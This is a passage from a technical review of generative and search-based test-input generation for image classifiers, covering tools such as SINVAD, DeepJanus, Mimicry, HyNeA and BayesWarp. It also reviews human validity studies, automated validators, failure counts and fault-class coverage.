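Each position in the first grid corresponds to a block of 128 × 128 pixels, about a sixteenth of the picture. Changing its activations can alter the content of the whole block, such as part of a building or a stretch of sky. In the last stage, each position corresponds to a single pixel. The earlier layers have already determined where each object goes, and moving an object would take coordinated changes to thousands of activations. Small perturbations at this stage mostly affect edges, colours and surface texture.

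Dunn and colleagues give the example of a volcano image that a classifier labelled "goldfish" after they perturbed all the generator's layers. The coarser changes darkened the sky, added erupting lava and put a rocky outcrop in the foreground. The finer ones altered the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud. When they perturbed different groups of layers separately, the same classifier could be robust to changes in one group and fragile to changes in another.

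The 2021 tests perturbed only the first six of the 18 layers, because people can usually name the features those layers control. This restriction also keeps the tests different from norm-bounded ones, because a search that could freely change the last layers could produce something close to ordinary pixel noise.

### SINVAD: searching with labels alone

A tester who can't compute gradients through the model needs another kind of search. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, present SINVAD, whose main search uses only the label that the model returns. SINVAD draws its pictures with a variational autoencoder. The encoder $E$ turns a seed picture $i_0$ into a latent code, a genetic algorithm searches among similar codes, and the decoder draws each one as a picture $i$. The algorithm then gives every picture a score, with lower scores being better:

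$$\text{score}(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the model's label has not changed,} \\ \|E(i) - E(i_0)\| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search looks for the image closest to the seed, in latent distance, that gets a different label. To speed up the search, SINVAD identifies the most important values in the latent code and resets some of the others to the seed's values.

This score leads the search to the model's decision boundary, where two labels are almost tied. The average gap between the classifier's confidence in its top two labels was 0.996 on ordinary MNIST pictures and 0.064 on SINVAD's. But when a good classifier nearly ties two labels, people often find the picture ambiguous too. Kang and colleagues asked about 300 people per dataset how strongly each picture resembled two given classes. They compared SINVAD's pictures with real ones and with the output of two pixel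 attacks, starting from the same seeds. SINVAD's picture was the most confusing of the four for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the seeds from a similar set of handwritten letters.

Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent space matches human perception, and it probably is. But the pictures are poor tests for this comparison, because a digit that people find about as much like a 7 as a 9 has no clear correct label, so the classifier can't be wrong about it.

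SINVAD can still help find faults if the tester counts its successes and ignores the individual pictures. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some of the training labels between pairs of classes, such as 0 and 1, trained a new network for each level of mixing, and recorded how often SINVAD could turn one class into the other. When they mixed up to 10% of the labels, the level of mixing had a correlation of 0.88 with SINVAD's success rate on MNIST, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary test error. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. With 20% or more of the labels mixed, the ordinary error was about as informative as SINVAD's success rate.

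The main drawback of SINVAD is having to train a good enough autoencoder. A simple one worked for handwritten digits, but the small ImageNet pictures needed a much larger model that can take up to 99 GB of graphics memory to train. Kang and colleagues used a pretrained copy.

### DeepJanus: editing a description of the input

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella introduced in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), does without a neural image generator. Instead, a person writes down a structured model of the input, and the search edits the numbers in that model. For handwritten digits, the model consists of Bézier curves, which are smooth lines controlled by a few points. The simplest curved kind has three points:

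$$B(s) = (1-s)^2 P_0 + 2(1-s)s\,P_1 + s^2 P_2, \qquad 0 \leq s \leq 1.$$

The stroke starts at $P_0$, ends at $P_2$ and bends towards $P_1$. Halfway along, at $s = 0.5$, the weights on $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the search moves $P_1$ up by four pixels, the middle of the stroke rises by two and the ends don't move. The digit is still made of smooth strokes, and a person can describe exactly how it changed.

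DeepJanus searches for a varied set of pairs of similar inputs on which the system behaves differently. These pairs trace what Riccio and Tonella call the frontier of behaviours, the region where the system stops working properly. A search can find this region using only the system's outputs. DeepJanus traced the frontier better than DLFuzz, a tool that perturbs existing inputs directly, although DeepJanus was built for this task.

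Most of the work comes before the search begins, when someone has to write the model of the input. That is feasible for digits, but Kang and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one by hand for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. The tests can also vary only in ways the input model allows, so one made of smooth strokes can't produce a smudge of ink.

### Mimicry: mixing two pictures

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes Mimicry, a test generator that uses StyleGAN. StyleGAN is a type of generative adversarial network that converts a random code into an intermediate code $w$, which controls the network's layers. A tester can therefore combine two pictures by mixing their $w$ codes at selected layers.

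The search draws a source picture, such as a 3, and asks the classifier for its second most likely label. If that is 8, Mimicry draws a code for an 8 and looks for a mixture that changes the classifier's answer:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,w_{\text{source}} + \lambda\,w_{\text{rival}}.$$

Choosing the runner-up class as the rival is efficient because the classifier already treats the two classes as similar. Mimicry improves a population of mixtures over many generations. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients.

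*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses a simpler search for $\lambda$. It repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, each time keeping the half in which the label changes. Ten rounds locate the change to within about 0.001. The search is guaranteed to find the smallest effective $\lambda$ only if the label changes just once between 0 and 1, and it may change more than once.

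The weakness of mixing is that adding the rival class's latent code also adds that class's content to the image. If enough of an 8 is mixed into a 3, the image becomes an 8, and a classifier is correct to change its answer. Mimicry also needs a generator that can produce images of a chosen class.

Merabishvili and colleagues tried to make the pictures more believable with truncation, which pulls each code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

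$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}).$$

Truncation with $\psi = 0.6$ keeps 60% of the code's distance from the average, while $\psi = 1$ leaves the code unchanged. On MNIST, reviewers accepted 20 of 25 tests at 0.6, compared with 11 of 25 without truncation. However, the average perceptual distance between the accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Truncation made the pictures look more like digits partly by making them more typical, so a tester gets more valid inputs but fewer unusual ones.

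### HyNeA: adapting a diffusion model to each test

Diffusion models generate better images than the older generators but are slow and hard to steer. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which steers a diffusion model with a second network. This network starts as a copy of parts of the diffusion model, and its output feeds back into the original through connections whose weights are initially zero. The copy therefore has no effect at first, and the diffusion model generates an ordinary image, which becomes the seed. HyNeA then trains the copy for this one test and leaves the original model unchanged.

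The loss gives equal weight to the cross-entropy for the target label, which HyNeA tries to lower, and the ℓ2 distance between the new image and the seed. HyNeA computes gradients through the classifier and all the denoising steps of the diffusion model, so it needs full access to both networks and a lot of memory.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and GIFTbench on three ImageNet classifiers (using ten classes), a classifier of facial attributes such as "smiling", and an object detector on road scenes. GIFTbench, a tool from the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, recombines a diffusion model's latent codes and adds noise to them. Each method made ten tests per class or attribute. The table's ranges cover the three ImageNet classifiers.

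| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: tests that changed the model's answer | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| ImageNet: answers outside the two intended labels | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
| ImageNet: average runs of the classifier per test | 17–25 | 2,485–2,529 | 282–700 |
| ImageNet: average seconds per test | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| Faces: tests that changed the model's answer | 100% | 1% | 47% |
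| Faces: average seconds per test | 221 | 52 | 1,217 |
| Road scenes: detections that changed | 100% | not tested | 72% |
| Road scenes: average seconds per test | 113 | not tested | 175 |

HyNeA needs few runs because it uses gradients to compute which direction to move at each step, while Mimicry has to generate and score about 2,500 images to find a good mixture. The difference in time is smaller because each HyNeA step takes longer. Mimicry was faster on faces, where its generator is much smaller, but it almost never succeeded. Its generator has no label for "smiling", so the search had no target to mix towards.

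A changed answer isn't necessarily a failure, because the picture may no longer show the original class. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the ImageNet test pictures still did, and they said yes in 79% of judgements for HyNeA, 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench. The study was small, with 20 respondents, 20 pictures each for HyNeA and Mimicry, and only four for GIFTbench. The face tests have no independent label, because the generator produces a random face and the classifier's first answer is treated as correct. If that answer was wrong, a change could be an improvement.

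The comparison also changes several things at once. On ImageNet, HyNeA used a recent diffusion model while Mimicry used an older type of generator, and HyNeA had access to gradients that the other two methods lacked. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's original objectives with their own loss. They estimate that Mimicry would take about 1,150 seconds per ImageNet test with a diffusion model, but they did not run that combination. HyNeA also requires the tester to tune its learning rate for each task. A test can take up to 20 minutes if the rate is too low, and the picture visibly degrades if it is too high.

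### Searching over descriptions

A tester can also search for failures using written descriptions, in a language-guided loop. A person or a language model describes images on which the tested model might fail, such as "a palace on an overcast day". The tester retrieves matching photographs from a large collection or generates matching images, then runs the tested model on them and checks its mistakes. If a description produces many real failures, the person or language model writes new ones based on it, such as "a palace in fog" or "a palace against a white sky".

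*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) introduced AdaVision, which keeps a person in the testing loop. It follows the software development cycle of finding a bug, fixing it and testing again. In the experiments, adapting the search to earlier results helped users discover more bugs. Training the model further on examples of those bugs then improved its performance on the same kinds of failure.

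This kind of loop needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems whose internals testers can't inspect. Its results are easier to interpret than a set of altered pictures, because a description that keeps producing failures suggests what the fault is. But it takes more human time to judge the pictures and decide where to look next.

Retrieving real photographs limits the tester to what the collection contains. A generator can draw rarer scenes, but they may not match what the tester asked for. Weissl and colleagues note that tools which rely on handwritten prompts can't guarantee that the pictures will have the intended properties. Testers can gain more control by replacing only part of a picture. Weissl and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Missaoui and others that uses a diffusion model to repaint selected regions and leaves the rest unchanged.

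### Where the bound goes

All of these methods still need a bound. Without one, a search would quickly turn the image of the palace into an image of a castle, then count the classifier's correct answer of "castle" as a failure. Most of the methods limit something other than the pixels.

| Method | What the search changes | Access it needs | What should keep the label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed GAN layers | Activations inside the generator | Gradients | A limit on the total perturbation |
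| SINVAD | The latent code of an autoencoder | Labels | A short latent distance from the seed |
| DeepJanus | Numbers in a handwritten model of the input | Outputs | Small edits to a structured description |
| Mimicry | A mixture of two latent codes | Confidence scores | A small share of the rival class |
| HyNeA | The weights of a steering network | Gradients | A penalty on pixel distance |
| Language-guided loops | Descriptions | Outputs | A class named in the description, and a person's check |

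Bounding the latent numbers instead of the pixels changes the shape of the permitted set. For example, a toy generator for 224 × 224 pictures might have two latent numbers. One sets the position of a plain 50 × 50 square, in units of the square's width, and the other sets the overall brightness, in steps of 0.01. A latent limit of 1 allows a change of 1 in either number. Changing the position number by 1 moves the square by its own width, which is a pixel change with an ℓ2 norm of about 61, as computed earlier. Changing the brightness number by 1 adds 0.01 to all 150,528 colour values, which has a norm of only 3.9.

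A norm ball in pixel space large enough to include the image with the moved square would also include images with a different correct label. The limit in latent space excludes nearly all of these because the generator can't produce them. It allows large changes in the few directions the generator has learned and none in the others.

The limit in latent space is only as reliable as the generator's separation of classes. If a small change to the latent code turns a wolf into a husky, the correct label changes even though the change is within the limit. Dunn and colleagues found that a tighter latent limit gives fewer altered labels but also fewer failures, the same trade-off that affects ε in pixel tests.

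Two of the recent tools still use pixel distance. HyNeA includes it as a penalty in its loss, so large changes are allowed but raise the loss. Merabishvili and colleagues use a fixed ℓ2 threshold and a measure of structural similarity to discard mixtures that differ too much from the source. Both approaches probably prevent some false alarms, but they also discourage large harmless changes, such as a new background.

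### What the generator can't draw and the proposer doesn't think of

A generator can't vary pictures in directions it lacks, so it misses any fault that shows only in pictures outside its range. This is a miss by constraint, just as it would be if the pictures lay outside a pixel ball. The tester knows where the pixel ball ends because ε sets the boundary, but nobody has a list of the pictures that BigGAN can't produce.

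Some of these gaps come from training. Generative adversarial networks are known to drop modes, meaning they never produce some kinds of picture in their training data. Dunn and colleagues built a classifier that distinguished oranges from lemons by whether they had leaves. Their method often removed leaves from oranges but seldom added them to lemons, most likely because the generator rarely produces lemons with leaves.

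Autoencoders can also fail to reproduce unusual pictures. Kang and colleagues passed an oddly written 7 through several small autoencoders, which returned it as a 3, a 4 or a 9. They also tested a ten-class classifier on small ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% after the large autoencoder had redrawn them and 32.6% after a simple one had. A search that generated its tests with the simple autoencoder would mostly test the classifier on damaged pictures.

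Other gaps in the tests come from the generator's training data. Kang and colleagues point out that if a face dataset contains few people from some ethnic group, the generator will rarely produce images of them, so the tests are unlikely to show that the classifier treats them badly. The problem is worse when the generator and the classifier are trained on the same dataset, as in the ImageNet experiments by Dunn and colleagues. Neither model has then seen the conditions missing from ImageNet, so the generator has trouble producing the images that the classifier is least prepared for. Training the generator on different data might help with this, but a better search won't.

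Language-guided loops are limited to conditions that the proposer thinks to describe. A person tends to suggest conditions that would confuse a person, such as fog or an odd angle. A classifier may instead depend on a pattern of fine texture that has no common name, so nobody will think to describe it. Using a language model as the proposer makes it practical to try thousands of descriptions, but they are still limited to what words can express.

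Because these gaps differ, each method can find failures that the other misses. A tester who suspects that leaves matter can ask for photographs of lemons on the branch, which BigGAN seldom generates. The gradient search of Dunn and colleagues added clouds above a palace without anyone suggesting them, a change that a tester would not request without already suspecting that weather mattered.

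## How many generated failures are real, and how testing tools compare

Researchers usually compare testing tools by counting the failures they report. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of tools that try to activate as much of a network as possible, describes the number of error-revealing inputs found within a fixed budget as the most common measure of error detection. That number includes false alarms. A failure is real if the input is valid and still has the same correct label as its seed, which someone has to check by looking at the images.

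### What people saw in the pictures

Riccio and Tonella had 220 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk look at pictures from five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz edit pixels. DeepXplore adds a patch of random pixels, changes the whole picture's brightness or alters random squares, while DLFuzz adds noise. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues, search inside a generative model. DeepJanus edits the curves that describe a digit.

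Each tool produced 100 misclassified pictures for MNIST, 100 for SVHN (small photographs of house numbers) and 20 for ImageNet, except that Riccio and Tonella didn't run DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no workable description of such complex pictures. Every seed showed a 5 in the digit datasets and a pizza in ImageNet. Two people looked at each picture. For the digit datasets, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the picture didn't show a digit. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the class the classifier had predicted, another real object and no real object. Each survey also included a picture with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella rejected the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

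The share of real failures is a product of two results:

$$\text{real share} = \text{share of valid pictures} \times \text{share of valid pictures that kept the label}.$$

For SINVAD on SVHN this is 0.90 × 0.09, or about 8%. People could read nine in ten of its pictures, but they usually read a digit other than 5, so the classifier may well have been right to change its answer. The table gives this product for each tool. Some of the figures may be off by a percentage point because the published percentages are rounded.

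| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| DeepXplore | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 5% | not tested |
| Feature Perturbations | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| SINVAD | 58% | 8% | 50% |

On both digit datasets, the two pixel tools had a larger share of real failures than the two tools that use generative models. Feature Perturbations had the largest share on ImageNet, but 20 pictures are too few to show that it beats DLFuzz. A tool with a true rate of 86% would still get 20 out of 20 about once in twenty tries.

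Riccio and Tonella think SINVAD did badly on the harder datasets because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it lets the generator's internal activations leave the range seen in training. The problem with DeepJanus is that its curves produce black-and-white outlines, which resemble MNIST digits but not photographs of house numbers.

DLFuzz's 48% on SVHN is harder to explain, because DLFuzz changes pictures only slightly. SVHN pictures are blurry and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may misread even unaltered ones. Measuring the same people's error rate on unaltered pictures would show how much of the loss comes from the tools.

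These results don't transfer directly to tests with a strict ε limit. DeepXplore and DLFuzz either have no distance limit or limit each step separately, so small changes can add up. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some pictures almost completely white or black. The study also covered only one class and one classifier per dataset and gave the tools unlimited time.

### The pictures that people disagreed about

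Riccio and Tonella dropped every picture that one person judged a valid input and the other didn't. This hardly affects MNIST, where the two agreed on at least 93% of each tool's pictures. On SVHN they agreed on only 68–76%, and the dropped pictures were probably the more ambiguous ones.

Of SINVAD's 100 SVHN pictures, 26 were dropped, and about six of the remaining 74 were real failures. The real share of all 100 would be about 6% if the dropped pictures were all false alarms and about 32% if they were all real failures. The same calculation gives 41–73% for DeepXplore, 35–62% for DLFuzz and 28–53% for Feature Perturbations. SINVAD therefore has a lower share than both pixel tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, whatever the dropped pictures showed, but the order of the other three tools could change. On ImageNet, SINVAD's 50% comes from five real failures among only ten pictures, because people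 disagreed about the other ten.

In their 2026 study of HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues let people answer "unsure" and reported the share of such answers as a separate ambiguity score. They also asked people to rate how realistic each picture looked from 0 to 1, and they say a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test even if people can identify the object. It would be valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition, so "validity" rates from different studies can measure different things.

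### Automated validators

Having people check every picture is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. Riccio and Tonella tested two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's own training data, then has it rebuild the picture being checked. If the copy is poor, the picture is probably unlike the training data, and the program rejects it. DAIV sets the threshold for rejection where it best separates ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing when the task is reading digits. SelfOracle fits a probability curve to the copying errors on training pictures and uses it to set a threshold that should wrongly reject only a chosen share of normal pictures, in this case 0.01%.

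The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but their mistakes favoured some tools over others. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz pictures that people had accepted. MNIST digits have a pure black background, so even faint grey noise can make a picture too unlike the autoencoder's training data. Tools with generative models did much better with the validators on MNIST because their models had learned from the same training data as the validators. On SVHN, the validators rejected all 46 of the outlined DeepJanus digits that people had accepted.

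On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, including four from SINVAD that people found meaningless. Their average accuracy was 87%, the same as a program that accepts every input would have scored.

Neither validator checks whether the label has changed. Both accepted all of SINVAD's SVHN pictures, so a tester who relied on them would have kept every false alarm. Validators can still remove some badly damaged pictures, but using them to decide which failures count biases a comparison towards tools that imitate the training data.

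### Rankings that reverse between datasets

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared SINVAD with three other tools on 1,000 correctly classified pictures from each of three datasets, but did not include a human check.

- DeepHunter applies changes such as brightness shifts and geometric transformations, guided by how much of the network they activate.
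- DeepFault looks for internal units that are active when the network makes mistakes, then alters pixels to activate them.
- AdvGAN trains a generator to produce perturbations, which it adds to real pictures.

Mzoughi and colleagues used two measures of success. The defect detection rate is the share of seeds for which at least one new version fails. The attack success rate is the share of all new versions that fail. If a tool makes ten versions of each of 100 seeds, and 70 seeds have exactly one failing version while the other 30 have none, the detection rate is 70% but the success rate is only 7%, because 70 of the 1,000 versions failed. DeepHunter's results on CIFAR-10 are similar.

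The table gives the detection rate, with the success rate in brackets.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per picture, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% (38.2%) | 72.0% (6.0%) | 34.0% (2.3%) | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% (1.0%) | 90.0% (90.0%) | 42.6% (42.6%) | 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% (99.1%) | 83.8% (83.8%) | 32.0% (32.0%) | 60 |
| SINVAD | 89.0% (89.0%) | 52.3% (80.2%) | 100% (100%) | 540 |

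AdvGAN has the highest detection rate on MNIST and the lowest on ImageNet. DeepFault detects almost no failures on MNIST but ranks first on CIFAR-10. Each dataset has its own classifier, so the changes in ranking could come from the images, the classifier or both.

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is an artefact of invalid images. Its autoencoder couldn't handle 300 × 300 pixel images and produced invalid ones, some of them black. If a classifier recognised a castle in the original image and gives the black one another label, the tool counts a failure. Riccio and Tonella had replaced this autoencoder with BigGAN for their own ImageNet test, and half of the images they kept were real failures. Because the two studies used different generators, their results for SINVAD on ImageNet are hardly comparable.

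Mzoughi and colleagues class AdvGAN and SINVAD as generative and the other two tools, including DeepHunter, as perturbation-based, and conclude that the generative tools excel on simple datasets. We can't infer from this how bounded tests compare with wider searches, because a tool can use a generative model and still stay close to its seed images. AdvGAN's generator produces a small perturbation of an existing picture, while DeepHunter can transform the whole picture. On ImageNet, AdvGAN's average perturbation was the smallest of the four at 1.28, compared with 12.26 for DeepHunter.

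To estimate how natural the tests looked, Mzoughi and colleagues used features from another neural network to measure the perceptual distance between each picture and its seed. More successful tools tended to produce more distant pictures. But a natural picture can also be some distance from its seed, as a good photograph of the same palace under cloud would be from the sunny one. DeepFault's CIFAR-10 pictures had the highest detection rate and the greatest distance, so some of its lead may consist of false alarms, but we can't tell from distance alone.

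### The same search with different generative models

Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic search with an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model so that differences in search method would not affect the comparison. For each model, they generated 100 seeds and discarded any that the classifier already got wrong. The search then ran for up to 250 rounds per seed and stopped when the classifier's label first changed. Two people checked each resulting picture, with 364 people taking part overall.

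The table shows how many reported failures people confirmed as real when the search used the larger of two mutation sizes.

| | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

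Nearly every usable seed led to a reported failure with all three image-generating models, but the share of these failures that were real ranged from 4% to 86%. The diffusion model was the worst of the three on simple digits but found the most real failures on complex images. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their table gives 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, about seven times as many.

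A higher count of reported failures can include fewer real ones. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced 66 reported failures with the smaller mutation size, of which 15 were real. With the larger size it produced 95, of which four were real. On MNIST with the smaller size, the diffusion model produced 44 reported failures, six of them real, while the GAN produced eight, five of them real. Overall, Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations harm validity or label preservation. On CIFAR-10, for example, the diffusion model produced 37 real failures with the larger size and 29 with the smaller.

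The share of generated failures that are real also depends on the class. With the diffusion model, 86% of the pizza failures were real, but only 53% of the teddy bear failures were. Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet figures all come from pizza, so they may be higher than they would be for other classes.

Both studies also used the same generator, BigGAN, for pizza. All 20 failures from Feature Perturbations were real, compared with 44 of 99 in the GAN search by Maryam and colleagues. Feature Perturbations alters activations in BigGAN's early layers, while the other search alters the latent code. That may explain the gap, although the classifiers also differed. Maryam and colleagues kept disputed pictures in the total without counting them as real, which lowers their shares. This way of counting can't explain the gap, because the assessors in the other study agreed on all 20 pictures.

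### What a real failure costs

The figures from Maryam and colleagues are detailed enough for a rough estimate of the computing time behind each real failure. The search generates 25 pictures per round, so

$$\text{time per real failure} \approx \frac{\text{seeds} \times \text{rounds per seed} \times 25 \times \text{time per picture}}{\text{real failures}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model takes about 26 minutes of generation time per real failure. Its 87 seeds, at an average of 14.18 rounds each, make about 30,800 pictures and yield 37 real failures. At 1.9 seconds per picture, generation takes 58,700 seconds in total. The GAN finds few real failures but generates a picture in under 2 milliseconds.

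| | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 seconds | 26 minutes |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet, pizza | 56 seconds | 12 minutes |

So the GAN needs at most a tenth of the computing time per real failure, even on the datasets where it does worst. These estimates leave out the time to run the classifier and train the generator. Maryam and colleagues report 15 days to train the ImageNet GAN and 30 minutes to adapt an existing diffusion model to the two classes.

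They also leave out the time people spend checking the reported failures. On CIFAR-10, someone has to look through about 14 reported failures from the GAN to find a real one, compared with two or three from the diffusion model. If two people judge each picture and each judgement takes ten seconds, finding a real failure takes nearly five minutes of human time for the GAN and less than one for the diffusion model. Whether the GAN is still cheaper depends on the price of an hour's labour relative to an hour on a graphics processor.

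Better seeds can also reduce the number of starting codes a search needs for each valid test. Merabishvili and colleagues studied truncation in the StyleGAN-based tool Mimicry, with two annotators judging which tests to accept. On MNIST without truncation, the search used 504 codes for 11 accepted tests, or about 46 each. An adaptive version gradually increases the truncation for each code until it gives a usable picture, so the search discards fewer codes. This version used 161 codes for 15 accepted tests, or about 11 each, and the accepted pictures were more varied than without truncation.

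Merabishvili and colleagues also tried a simpler search that increases the truncation until the classifier's answer changes, without mixing in a second class. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, it produced 25 accepted tests from 93 starting codes. Neither method is best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version used about 20 codes per accepted test, while a fixed, strong truncation used about seven. These counts don't measure computing time, because the adaptive version may generate several pictures from one code.

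Comparisons among the other tools are cruder. Based on the times and the small set of human judgements from Weissl and colleagues, HyNeA takes roughly 80 to 125 seconds per ImageNet test that keeps its label, and Mimicry takes more than six minutes. In the results of Mzoughi and colleagues, AdvGAN has the lowest detection rate on ImageNet but takes the least time per failing seed, at about three minutes, compared with 29 for DeepFault and 53 for DeepHunter. Nobody checked the images from these last three tools, so their times are per reported failure.

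### Thousands of failures under a fixed budget

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, compared tools under a limit of 10,000 changes per seed, with the same 100 seeds for each dataset. Their own tool, BayesWarp, uses a saliency map, which scores how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's answer, and changes only the most influential regions. A statistical model learns from the changes already tried and gives each candidate $u$ a score:

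$$a(u) = \mu(u) + \kappa\,\sigma(u).$$

Here $\mu(u)$ is the predicted progress towards a wrong answer, $\sigma(u)$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\kappa$ is set to 1. If one change has a predicted value of 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.1 and another has 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3, their scores are 0.5 and 0.6. BayesWarp tries the second because it could do much better than predicted. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on one promising direction.

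On a CIFAR-10 network, the best version of BayesWarp reported an average of 5,265 failures, compared with just over 4,000 for a rival tool, NSGen, and 1,982 for another, SUNTest. It also found at least one failure for every seed, while SUNTest did so for 59%. The comparison isn't completely uniform, because Duan and colleagues ran each rival on only two of the three datasets and used the settings from the original papers for some of them.

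BayesWarp's count is high partly because, after finding a change that flips the answer, it keeps looking for more around the same seed and target label. On one MNIST network, 3,829 reported failures came from 49% of the seeds. The search by Maryam and colleagues stops at the first failure for each seed, so the two totals can't be meaningfully compared.

Any change of label counts as a failure in this study, and no person checked whether the new label was wrong. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their failures as violations of stability rather than correctness. They measure how similar each test is to its seed by comparing another network's internal representations of the two pictures. The typical similarity on MNIST was about 0.90, where identical pictures score 1. But a 3 and an 8 in the same handwriting might also score highly, so this measure can't replace checking the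 label. BayesWarp also lets pixel values go 10% beyond the normal range, and an ordinary image file can't store those values.

### What a failure count can support

A raw count of failures is useful when the share that are real is known or unlikely to differ much between the tests being compared. It can show, for example, that one gradient search finds more failures than another inside the same small norm ball, where most perturbed inputs should keep their original labels. It can't rank a norm-bounded test against an adaptive generator, because anywhere from a few per cent to nearly all of the generator's failures may be real. Even with carefully checked labels, a thousand failures may all come from one fault.

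Even with a single tool, failure counts can mislead a developer who wants to know whether a model has improved. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella found that failing inputs generated for a high-quality model are more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one. As a model improves, invalid pictures that nobody could label may make up more of the remaining count, so the count may understate the improvement.

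In the human checks, slight pixel changes gave fewer false alarms than latent searches on handwritten digits, but there was no consistent gap on photographs. None of these studies ran both a strong norm-bounded attack, such as AutoAttack, and an adaptive generator with the same seeds and budget, and then had people check both sets of failures.

Riccio and Tonella suggest using the two approaches together. A generative model would create new pictures, a validator would filter them, and a pixel tool would search near each one that remained. The pixel tool would no longer depend on an existing dataset for its seeds, and its small changes would usually preserve the seeds' labels. But those labels have to be correct in the first place, and the validators Riccio and Tonella tested can't check whether they are.

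## How coverage of fault classes is measured

If a search adds clouds to 1,000 photographs of palaces, a classifier that relies on the sky may misclassify all of them because of that one fault. A developer might learn more from a search that finds only three failures, one caused by the sky, one by snow on the ground and one by scaffolding.

Failures on ordinary images also come in groups. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the 9,270 MNIST digits that a small network misread and sorted them into 85 groups of similar mistakes, an average of roughly 100 per group.

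### Fault-class coverage

A fault class is a category of faults that share a cause or an input feature, such as reliance on the background. A test suite reveals a class if at least one of its tests fails because of a fault in that class. Fault-class coverage is then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed fault classes that the suite reveals}}{\text{all listed fault classes}}.$$

The table shows an example with invented numbers. Two test suites each contain 100 failures of a building classifier, and each failure has been traced to one of eight listed fault classes.

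| Fault class (invented) | Failures in suite A | Failures in suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise | 62 | 0 |
| Faint stripes | 27 | 0 |
| Slight colour tint | 11 | 4 |
| Cloudy sky | 0 | 41 |
| Snow on the ground | 0 | 30 |
| Building off-centre | 0 | 17 |
| Night-time | 0 | 8 |
| Scaffolding | 0 | 0 |

Suite A reveals three of the eight classes (37.5% coverage) and suite B reveals five (62.5%). Colour tint is the only class both reveal, so together they reveal 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 classes (87.5%). A developer who already has suite B therefore gains 25 percentage points by adding suite A. If B had already revealed all three of A's classes, adding A would not have increased coverage. A comparison of two kinds of test therefore needs to include their overlap as well as the coverage of each.

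One failure is enough to count a class as covered, so false alarms can inflate coverage. If B's four colour-tint failures all came from invalid pictures, its coverage would drop to 50%. A larger suite also has more chances to hit each class, so the suites should be similar in size or in the resources they use.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests must never lower a coverage measure, that the order of the tests must not affect it, and that it needs a known maximum so developers can tell when to stop. Fault-class coverage meets all three requirements once the list of fault classes is fixed. But testers rarely have a complete list, or a record of which class caused each failure, so researchers have proposed substitutes that are easier to compute.

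### Neuron coverage

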